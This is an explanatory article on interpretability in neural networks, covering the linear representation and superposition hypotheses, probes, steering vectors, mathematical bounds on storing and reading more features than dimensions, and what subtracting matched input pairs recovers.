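# Superposition and linear representations in neural networks: when features share dimensions and what counterfactual differences recover

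## Features, directions and shared dimensions

A neural network turns its input into numbers and then does arithmetic on them. To find out what information a network has extracted from a sentence or picture, researchers have to work out how the numbers encode that information. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, and two hypotheses guide much of it. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents properties of its input as directions in a space of numbers. The superposition hypothesis is that it represents more properties than the space has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Neither hypothesis has been proven for the large language models behind today's chatbots.

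### Activation vectors and neurons

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them using weights set by training, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list a layer outputs for a given input is called the activation vector. A vector with *d* entries is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and in language models *d* is often in the thousands.

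Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps an activation vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so the vector at any depth equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers so far have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The model takes the inner product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A larger inner product makes that token more probable as the next one.

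The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 3 + 8 = 11. It also equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

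A neuron, loosely, is a single entry in an activation vector, or the axis along which that entry varies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word only for axes that matter to the computation. The axes matter where a layer applies a ReLU, because the function acts on each entry separately, and this creates some pressure for features to line up with them. Elsewhere the axes are arbitrary. For example, multiplying every vector in a table of word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, would change the entries but not the model's outputs, so it makes little sense to ask what the fifth entry stands for.

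Neuron axes are always orthogonal to one another. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* points out that the vectors that seem to represent independent features mostly do not line up with neurons and are not even orthogonal to one another. The superposition hypothesis is an attempt to explain why.

### What counts as a feature

Here, a feature is a property of the input whose value the network may represent, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". The value may be either 0 or 1, or it may vary by degree. This definition works for examples, but nobody has settled which properties count as features.

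Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow, because the protein-folding model AlphaFold might rely on some chemical structure for which chemists have no concept yet. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

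Barez and colleagues define "feature" differently. They call the reusable unit of information a concept, and the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to it a feature. The feature's activation must both predict the concept and causally affect what the model does about it. A property that an observer can decode from the activations but that the model does not use therefore has no feature under this definition, though it does under the input-property definition. Readers comparing papers have to check which definition is in use, because "finding a feature" can imply a causal claim in one paper and not in another.

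### The linear representation hypothesis

An early example of features as directions comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in text. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If this holds generally, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", and that vector represents gender.

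Solving analogies with word embeddings works less generally than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on the analogy tests first reported for it but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied set. The survey also traces the recent popularity of the term "linear representation hypothesis" to Elhage and colleagues' paper, and counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

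Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation vector in terms of features, each with a meaning that does not depend on the values of the others. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction. Together they give

*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₘ*w*ₘ

where *h* is the activation vector, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the values of *m* features on this input, and *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are their representation directions. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. Nothing about recognising French is linear in the raw text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is a weighted sum.

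There are several reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly represented feature in one step, while a nonlinear encoding would take more layers to decode. A neuron that matches its input against a template also produces a linear signal by default, because its output grows with the quality of the match. And a network that keeps features on separate directions may be able to apply what it learned about one feature to combinations that were not in its training data. These efficiency arguments make linear representations likely but not certain.

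#### Three readings

"Linearly represented" covers at least three different claims. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe the hypothesis as a family of claims.

On the displacement reading, changing a feature moves the activation vector by a constant step, whatever else is in the input, as in the king/queen example. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish a strict form, where the step is always the same vector, from a looser one, where the steps lie along the same line but differ in length.

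On the readout reading, a linear function *r*·*h* + *b* recovers the feature from the activations *h*, where *r* is a readout direction and *b* is a constant. The function's output is either the feature's value or a score that can be converted into its probability.

On the sum reading, the activation vector is a weighted sum of representation directions, as in the formula above. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis in this form.

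The sum reading implies the displacement reading in its strict form. If *x*₁ rises from 0 to 1 and every other value stays fixed, *h* changes by exactly *w*₁. The sum reading does not imply that linear functions can read every feature exactly, which is impossible when there are more freely varying features than dimensions. A good linear readout also does not imply a constant displacement. For example, French and English texts might lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so that a linear classifier separates them perfectly, while the displacement from an English text to its French translation varies in direction from text to text.

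Representation directions and readout directions are both lists of *d* numbers, but Yao and colleagues explain why they are not interchangeable. Suppose someone doubles the first entry of every activation vector in a layer and halves the weights that the next layer applies to that entry. The network's outputs stay the same. A representation direction of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activation vectors and scales with them. A readout direction of (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical and now have a cosine of 0.8, although the network computes the same function. Identifying one with the other therefore requires an additional assumption about how to measure angles in the space, which training does not supply.

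#### All features or some

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all features that way. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version "much more speculative", and added that finding many linearly represented features is not necessarily strong evidence for the strong one.

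The best-known difficulty for the strong version is how models represent days and months. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, places the days of the week around a circle and does the same with the months of the year. A single direction cannot represent the weekly cycle, because a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. The circle may still count as a linear representation, since it lies in a plane and, as Yao and colleagues observe, linearity need not require a feature to be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues later retitled their paper with the narrower claim that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear". Lee and colleagues also list a case that is harder to reconcile with linearity, in which a GRU, an older type of network, encodes a token's position in concentric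 shells.

By contrast, no counterexample can refute the weak version, which claims only that "some" features are represented linearly, because a nonlinear feature may not be one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, layer, feature and dataset. For now, it is sensible to treat linearity as Barez and colleagues do, as an approximation that works well in some settings and fails in others.

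### Superposition, and neurons that respond to several things

A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions. If a network represents *m* features in that space and *m* is larger than *d*, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and the superposition hypothesis is that trained networks do it on a large scale. The hypothesis is plausible because, when *d* is large, the space has room for far more nearly orthogonal directions than orthogonal ones.

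The superposition hypothesis arose from the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve more than one feature. Polysemanticity and superposition are different phenomena, though people often treat them as the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example of two features in two dimensions.

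The two features in this example are "mentions a dog" and "is in French", each with value 0 or 1. If each has a neuron to itself, the dog direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees makes the dog direction roughly (0.71, 0.71) and the French direction roughly (−0.71, 0.71). The readings in the last two columns are inner products of the activation vector with these rotated directions.

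| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "dog" | Reading for "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with a dog | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| French, no dog | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| French, with a dog | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 2 fires for dogs and for French, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone. But the two features have two dimensions, their directions are still at right angles, and each can be read perfectly. The polysemanticity comes entirely from the choice of axes. Each neuron would represent a single feature if we defined the features as "dog plus French" and "dog minus French", but Elhage and colleagues wanted to exclude such mixtures. Whether the neurons are polysemantic therefore depends on the disputed definition of a feature.

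Suppose a third feature, "is a question", has the direction (0, 1). Three directions cannot all be orthogonal in a plane, and this one has an inner product of 0.71 with each of the other two. An English statement about a dog therefore gives a reading of 0.71 for "is a question", when the correct reading is 0. This error is called interference. It gets worse when several features are active together. A French statement about a dog has the activation vector (0, 1.41), so its reading for "is a question" is 1.41, while a real question that is neither about a dog nor in French gets only 1. Rotating all three directions together does not reduce the interference, because the angles between them stay the same.

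Interference does less damage when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Most text does not mention dogs, and most is not in French, so those two features rarely interfere with the reading of a third at the same time. A nonlinear step can also remove small spurious readings. Elhage and colleagues proposed that when features are sparse enough, a network gains more from representing extra features than it loses to interference.

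Researchers disagree somewhat about how strictly to define superposition. Elhage and colleagues require only that the representation directions outnumber the dimensions (in their terms, that the matrix of inner products between the directions is not invertible). Shi and colleagues, following earlier work by Prieto and colleagues, require that a single decoding procedure recover all the features to within a stated error. Without some such condition, a representation could have so many directions that no feature was recoverable and still count as superposition. Their basic definition is looser in another respect, because it covers overlapping features even when there are fewer features than dimensions. In the more common usage, superposition requires more features than dimensions.

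Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons. They add that dictionary-learning methods, which break activation vectors into sparse sums of learned directions, can find interpretable features even without superposition. They still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition can also occur in word embeddings, where the axes have no meaning and the question of polysemantic neurons does not arise.

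### Pairs, differences, probes and steering

To study a feature in a trained network, researchers first have to estimate its direction, because the directions *w* are not known in advance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses the sentence openings "He is the" and "Il est le", an example that can illustrate all the main tools.

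Two inputs form a counterfactual pair if they differ in one chosen feature, such as language, and match in the rest. Outputs can also form pairs, such as "king" and "roi". The chosen feature must be able to vary independently of the others. Language and gender can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but "English or French" and "English or Russian" cannot vary independently of each other. The other features seldom match perfectly. "Le" marks the coming noun as masculine and "the" does not, so if the French input in every pair ends in "le", grammatical gender marking changes along with language. A feature that changes systematically with the chosen one is a confound. Images are even harder to match, because two photographs hardly ever differ in only one respect.

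The difference vector is the activation vector for "Il est le" minus the one for "He is the", usually averaged over many such pairs. The *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) does the same with the vectors of single words, averaging over English and Spanish pairs such as "good" and "bueno". Averaging reduces the effect of differences specific to particular sentences, but it doesn't remove a confound, because a confound is present in every pair.

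A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts a feature from activation vectors. To build one that distinguishes French from English, one would collect the vectors for many texts in each language, label them, and fit a readout direction that gives French texts high scores and English texts low ones. The texts do not need to be matched, which is convenient, but Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts were disproportionately about men, the probe could learn to take maleness as a sign of French.

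Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. For example, one can give the model "He is the", add the difference vector, and check whether "roi" becomes more likely relative to "king". Park and colleagues treat this as a separate sense of "linear representation", in which a vector represents language if adding it changes the language of the output without changing other concepts.

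Success with one of these tools does not guarantee success with the others. An accurate probe for French shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A vector that steers the model into French affects its behaviour but may not be the direction the model ordinarily uses. A difference vector could match the representation direction exactly, yet interference could still make a readout along it very inaccurate.

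Subtraction is the simplest of these operations and seems the safest, since it should cancel whatever the two inputs share, but it may not isolate the direction of a single feature. In superposition, the direction for French shares its dimensions with the directions of many other features. When a researcher subtracts the activations on "He is the" from those on "Il est le", the remainder could be the direction for French itself or a blend of it with all the directions that overlap it.

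## Proofs about storing and reading more features than dimensions

When features outnumber dimensions, some representation directions must overlap. The harm depends on how many features are active at once and on the method used to read them. In an idealised layer where every direction is known, both effects follow from fairly simple mathematics.

### Signal and interference

Suppose a layer with *d* dimensions represents *n* features, so that its activation vector *h* is the weighted sum *x*₁*w*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ. A linear readout estimates feature *i* by taking the inner product of *h* with a readout direction *r*ᵢ. The inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the reading splits into two parts:

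*r*ᵢ·*h* = (*r*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ + Σ (*r*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ, where the sum runs over all features *j* other than *i*

The first part is the signal and the second is the interference. Ideally, *r*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ is 1 and every other *r*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ is 0. Shi and colleagues include a third part, *r*ᵢ·*ξ*, where *ξ* is what remains of a real activation vector after subtracting the weighted sum of features.

The simplest readout direction for a feature is its own representation direction, *r*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ. The interference then depends on the overlaps *w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ between representation directions. Other readout directions can do better, as a later example shows.

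### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition shows why the method of reading matters. Shi and colleagues take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and store them in a single number. The representation directions are +1 and −1, so *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

A ReLU decoder can read the two features by estimating the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). Both estimates are exact when at most one feature is active. When both are active, which happens with probability *p*², *h* is 0, so both estimates are incorrectly 0.

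The usual score for such estimates is *R*², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Here the mean squared error is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so *R*² = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*). This is 0.89 for features active on a tenth of inputs and 0.99 for features active on a hundredth, and it approaches 1 as features become rarer.

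The best linear estimate of the first feature is *p* + *h*/2, and its *R*² is exactly 1/2 however rare the features are. For rare features, this estimate is about ½ when only the first feature is active (it should be 1) and about −½ when only the second is (it should be 0). A larger multiple of *h* would reduce the first error and increase the second. These errors occur whenever only one feature is active, so as features become rarer, the errors' frequency falls only as fast as *p*, while the frequency of the ReLU decoder's errors falls as fast as *p*². A linear probe fitted to this layer would therefore get a mediocre score for a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

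Sharing the dimension reduces the error only if the features are rare enough. If the layer stored just the first feature and the decoder always output 0 for the second, the total squared error would be *p*. Sharing gives 2*p*², which is lower when *p* is below 1/2. It is fairer to compare sharing with a decoder that outputs the second feature's average instead of 0, and sharing then has the lower error only when *p* is below 1/3.

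Nonlinear decoding also has limits. Three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have inner products of −½ with one another. A ReLU removes these negative readings, so any single active feature can be recovered exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so the activation vector is the same when all three features are equally active as when none is, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

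### How much the directions must overlap

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and there the unavoidable overlap between any two directions is small. For *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, with *n* larger than *d*, the Welch bound gives

largest |*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ| ≥ √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this bound is about 0.03, so at least one pair of directions must be 1.7 degrees or more away from a right angle. With a million features in the same space, the bound rises only to 0.032.

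The proof uses the *n*-by-*n* matrix of inner products *w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to *n*. At most *d* of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in *d* dimensions, so their squares sum to at least *n*²/*d*. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum. Subtracting the *n* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d* for the squared overlaps between different features. There are *n*(*n* − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the average squared overlap is at least (*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1)), and the largest must be at least the average.

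But small overlaps add up. In the example, the squared overlaps of one direction with the 9,999 others sum to at least 9 on average. If all 10,000 features varied independently and equally, the interference in a reading along *w*ᵢ would have about nine times the variance of the signal. Better readout directions help, but Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can reduce the average squared error below (*n* − *d*)/*n* of the features' variance, or 90% in this example.

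### Interference from many active features

These variance calculations suggest that linear readouts work very poorly under superposition, though the readouts work better when only *k* features are active at once and *k* is much smaller than *n*.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses unit vectors drawn uniformly at random in *d* dimensions. The inner product of two of these vectors has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. If *k* other features are active with value 1, the interference is the sum of *k* inner products. Their variances add up to *k*/*d*, so the interference is typically about √(*k*/*d*). With 100 other active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16.

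The interference is this small because positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. A typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, so if 100 of them had the same sign, the interference would be about 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

Even an interference of 0.16 is a problem when there are many features to read. Suppose the decoder counts a feature as active if its reading exceeds ½. That threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so about one inactive feature in 1,500 would cross it by chance. With a million features, the decoder would report nearly 700 false positives alongside the 100 active features.

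The layer must therefore be wide enough for the largest interference among all *n* readings to be small. For noiseless activations and random directions, Vompa proves that the probability of any reading being off by *ε* or more is at most 2*n*·exp(−*dε*²/2*k*). To keep this probability below *δ*, it suffices that

*d* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*n*/*δ*)

Because *n* appears only inside the logarithm, adding features requires few extra dimensions. About 1,500 dimensions are enough for a million features, 10 of them active, with an error below ½ and a failure probability of 1%.

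A linear readout can have a poor *R*² and still separate active from inactive features almost without mistakes, so whether it "works" can depend entirely on the choice of score. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions and 10 features active on each input, the interference is typically 0.1, so the mean squared error is about 0.01. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand has a variance of only 0.001, a tenth of the error, which makes *R*² about −9. Yet readings are near 1 for active features and near 0 for inactive ones, and a threshold of ½ is five standard deviations from either. For a rare feature, *R*² mostly reflects small errors on the many inputs where the feature is absent.

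### Representing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the sum reading. The second, linear accessibility, is a strict form of the readout reading. It requires every feature to have a readout direction whose inner product with the activations is within *ε* of the feature's value on every input with at most *k* active features. The active features can take any values from −1 to 1.

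A neuron in the next layer can take the inner product with a feature's direction in one step, but the result includes interference from other features. Storing a feature and reading it are therefore separate claims, though people often treat them as one. Elhage and colleagues did so when they argued that the next layer can read a linearly represented feature in one step.

For accurate readings, each feature's readout direction *r*ᵢ must satisfy *r*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ ≈ 1, where *w*ᵢ is its representation direction, and *r*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ ≈ 0 for every other feature *j*. The representation directions need not be nearly orthogonal to one another.

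Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation directions overlap. If these are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, a text about a happy cat has the activation vector (1.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own representation direction gives 1.6 instead of the correct 1. The readout direction (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to the "happy" direction and has an inner product of 1 with the "cat" direction, so it gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. Likewise, the readout direction (0, 1.25) gives the correct value of 1 for "happy".

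This correction magnifies any noise in the activations. The readout direction for "cat" has length 1.25, so it increases noise by a quarter. If the two representation directions had a cosine of 0.99, the readout would need a length of about 7 and would magnify noise by the same factor. Perfect cancellation for every feature is possible only when there are no more features than dimensions. With more features, readouts can at best be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation directions.

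Garg and colleagues give a much stranger example than the cat one. They take nearly orthogonal vectors *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, *a* and *b*, and set *w*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *λa* and *r*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *λb*. With *λ* = 3, any two representation directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout directions, but a feature's readout direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own representation direction. The readings are still accurate because *a* and *b* are nearly orthogonal, so the large shared parts hardly affect *r*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ. To guarantee the same accuracy, the proof needs (1 + *λ*)⁴ times as many dimensions, which is 256 times as many here.

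Such arrangements require long vectors. If all representation and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's two vectors must point in nearly the same direction, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal. But lengths, like angles, depend on the choice of coordinates, which training does not fix.

So the cosines between representation directions do not determine how much interference there would be with a well-chosen readout. Distinguishing representation directions from readout directions also clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, a widely used dictionary-learning method. They learn one vector to detect each feature and another to rebuild the activations from it, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues consider the detecting vector a readout direction and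 the rebuilding vector a representation direction.

### How many dimensions reading requires

Without a restriction on the decoder, the features can be read from quite few dimensions. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the entries are the feature values and the measurements are the *d* activations. A standard decoder returns the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce exactly the observed *h*. In 2006, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed that this method can exactly recover every list with at most *k* nonzero entries when *d* is of order *k* log(*n*/*k*).

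Every small group of the directions must be nearly orthogonal. Random directions usually satisfy this, but the three directions at 120 degrees do not. The decoder is also nonlinear. It solves a new optimisation problem for each input, and its answer for the sum of two activation vectors is generally not the sum of its answers for each.

Linear readouts need more dimensions than the optimising decoder. Garg and colleagues prove that *d* of order *k*² log *n* is enough for a linear readout, and that *d* must be at least of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*). The two bounds nearly match, so the required number of dimensions grows close to quadratically with the number of active features, while for the optimising decoder it grows linearly.

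The number of features a layer can hold still grows exponentially with its width when *k* is fixed. For a million features, with 10 active at once and an error below ½, the constants in the proof give a width of about 22,000 dimensions. Increasing the number of features to a trillion only doubles that width, but having 20 active at once instead of 10 quadruples it.

#### Why order *k*² log *n* is enough

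The proof uses each feature's representation direction as its readout and picks the directions at random. Each of the *d* entries of a direction is +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, decided by a coin flip, so every direction has length 1. The inner product of two directions is an average of *d* independent terms, each +1 or −1. The probability that its absolute value exceeds *μ* is at most 2·exp(−*dμ*²/2).

There are fewer than *n*²/2 pairs of directions. If *d* is somewhat larger than (4/*μ*²) ln *n*, the probabilities for all the pairs sum to less than 1, so at least one choice of coin flips keeps every overlap below *μ*. Setting *μ* = *ε*/*k* keeps the total interference below *ε*, because at most *k* features are active and each contributes less than *ε*/*k* to any other reading. The square in *k*² comes from the *μ*² in the requirement on *d*.

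#### Why linear readouts cannot do much better

The cat example shows that readout directions can compensate for overlapping representation directions, so proving that too many representation directions in too few dimensions must overlap does not prove that the readings fail. Garg and colleagues instead study the *n*-by-*n* matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *r*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ. Row *i* contains everything that affects the reading of feature *i*.

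The rank of this matrix, the number of dimensions its rows span, is at most *d*. Accurate readings require diagonal entries close to 1. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if *d* is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than *ε*/*k* in absolute value.

A reading fails only if about *k* such entries are in the same row, because each contributes only slightly more than *ε*/*k*. To find these entries, the proof applies Alon's result to every group of *n*/(4*k* + 1) features. Each group has its own smaller matrix, also of rank at most *d*, so the group contains a pair of features that interfere by more than *ε*/*k*.

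The next step uses a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two features that interfere this much. Every group of *n*/(4*k* + 1) points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, the graph therefore has enough lines that at least one row of the matrix contains 2*k* large off-diagonal entries. At least *k* of these have the same sign. Activating those *k* features makes the reading of the row's own feature wrong by more than *ε*, which contradicts the assumption that all readings were accurate.

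#### What changes the requirement

Adding a constant to each inner product and applying a ReLU, as neurons usually do, does not reduce the width needed. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for features with values 0 and 1, when each readout has its own threshold and only has to report whether its feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate inputs that a threshold could not. The one-dimensional example does not contradict the theorem, because its decoder fails when both features are active, and the theorem covers only decoders that succeed on every combination of up to *k* features.

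A decoder needs fewer dimensions if it doesn't have to work for every combination of active features. Vompa's bound grows with *k* instead of *k*² because it covers one set of active features, chosen without regard to their directions. The decoder may fail on other sets, whose overlaps may add together. For a million features with 10 active, relaxing the requirement accounts for most of the difference between 1,500 dimensions and 22,000.

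| Method of reading | Guarantee | Order of *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear readouts | Small error for every combination of up to *k* active features | *k*² log *n* is enough; (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) is necessary |
| Fixed linear readouts, random directions | Small error, with high probability, for any one combination | *k* log *n* is enough |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery for every combination | *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough |

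### Computing takes more room than storing

A network has to derive new features from old ones as well as store them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies layers that compute *n* new features, each of which is active when two particular input features both are, such as "mentions a dog and is in French". Storing *n* such features can take as few as about log *n* neurons when only a few are active at once, but computing them takes at least about √(*n* log *n*) neurons.

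The lower bound comes from counting. If a network's weights can be set to compute any list of *n* such combinations, each list needs different weights, and specifying one list takes on the order of *n* log *n* bits. A layer of *d* neurons has about *d*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *d*² must be at least on the order of *n* log *n*. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with about √*n*·log *n* neurons. When each input feature is used in only a few combinations, they assign a random set of neurons to each combination, send both input features to those neurons and subtract 1, so that the ReLU passes a signal only if both features are active.

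A layer of *d* neurons can therefore compute at most about *d*²/log *d* features of this kind, although it could store exponentially many. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. A particular list may need far fewer neurons. For instance, Hänni and colleagues found a way to compute all the pairwise combinations of a fixed set of features with fewer neurons than this limit would require.

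### What the theorems leave open

Nobody can apply these formulas directly to a language model, because nobody knows its *n* or *k*. Adler and Shavit note that Anthropic researchers extracted about twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and thought the full set was quite likely orders of magnitude larger.

The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic for real text, because a network does not have to handle every combination of features equally well. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which almost never occur together and can share dimensions with little interference. Other features, such as the days of the week, may share dimensions because they are related.

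Related features also make Vompa's more optimistic bound harder to apply, because it assumes independent random directions. "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which makes each easier to detect when they occur together, as they usually do. The same overlap would make them harder to detect correctly in a text about Christmas in July. The directions in a trained model are unlikely to be close to random, so the figure of 1,500 dimensions is best taken as an illustration of how the number of dimensions needed scales.

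It is also unclear how networks read their own features. Linear readouts suit a single neuron, but several layers together could do something closer to sparse optimisation, and Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement iterative algorithms of this kind. If a model does this, it could hold features that no linear probe reads well. Vompa tested several decoders on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B by replacing its activations with each decoder's reconstruction. A standard one-step decoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. A 32-step decoder that finds features one at a time raised it by only 0.041, but a 16-step decoder of a different design raised it by 0.132. These results are weak evidence about how the model reads features, since a decoder can reconstruct activations well using directions that the model does not use.

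A network also does not need to recover every feature. Garg and colleagues observe that if the next layer has *d*₂ neurons, it has only *d*₂ linear readouts, far too few to extract exponentially many features one by one. The layer presumably combines features instead, and a combination may tolerate more interference than an accurate reading of each feature would.

The constructions prove that good arrangements of directions exist, but not that training finds them. They also assume the directions are known, whereas a researcher has to estimate them, for example by subtracting the activations on matched pairs of inputs. A feature could therefore be perfectly recoverable from a layer even if its direction is hard to find.

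## What subtracting a matched pair recovers

If activations are a weighted sum of feature directions and the two members of a counterfactual pair differ in only one feature, subtracting one member's activations from the other's gives that feature's direction exactly, however much the directions overlap. Overlap causes problems when someone uses the direction to read the feature or steer the model.

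### Why the other features cancel

Let *h*⁺ be the activation vector on the input that has feature *i*, and *h*⁻ the vector on its partner. Write *x*ⱼ⁺ and *x*ⱼ⁻ for the values of feature *j* on the two inputs. Both vectors are sums over the same directions, so

*h*⁺ − *h*⁻ = Σ (*x*ⱼ⁺ − *x*ⱼ⁻) *w*ⱼ, where the sum runs over all features *j*

If only feature *i* changes, the terms for all other features cancel and the difference between the two vectors is (*x*ᵢ⁺ − *x*ᵢ⁻) *w*ᵢ. If the feature goes from 0 to 1, this is *w*ᵢ. Anything else the two vectors share, such as a constant the layer adds on every input, also cancels.

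This argument does not depend on the angles between the directions or on the number of dimensions. A clean pair would give the right direction in a layer with a million features and 1,000 dimensions, even if no linear readout could recover the features' values. Reading a feature's value from a single activation vector is harder because the vector also contains every other active feature. Subtraction cancels those interfering features because both vectors in the pair contain them in the same amounts.

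Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, illustrate matched-pair subtraction with two features whose directions are not at right angles. The difference within each pair still lies along the chosen feature's direction, but the boundary between the two groups tilts, so a classifier would find a different vector. In a simulation in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that the statistics that best tracked recovery of the true direction were almost unrelated to the overlap between features.

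Methods other than taking the mean difference can fail on the same pairs, even with ideal data. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider a dataset in which every pair differs by the same vector *v*\*, so the mean difference is *v*\*. Because the differences do not vary, they have no first principal component, which would be the direction in which they vary most. The first principal component of the activations themselves can be almost orthogonal to *v*\*, and a classifier may find roughly the right direction but the wrong length.

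Im and Li also prove that, for any set of pairs, adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This holds even for badly matched pairs, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether the vector corresponds to one feature or several.

### Three directions in a plane

The previous section's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, make a good test because every pair overlaps. Their coordinates are *w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

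Suppose feature 2 is active on both members of a pair and feature 1 on only one of them. The activation vectors are (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). Their difference is (1, 0), which is exactly *w*₁.

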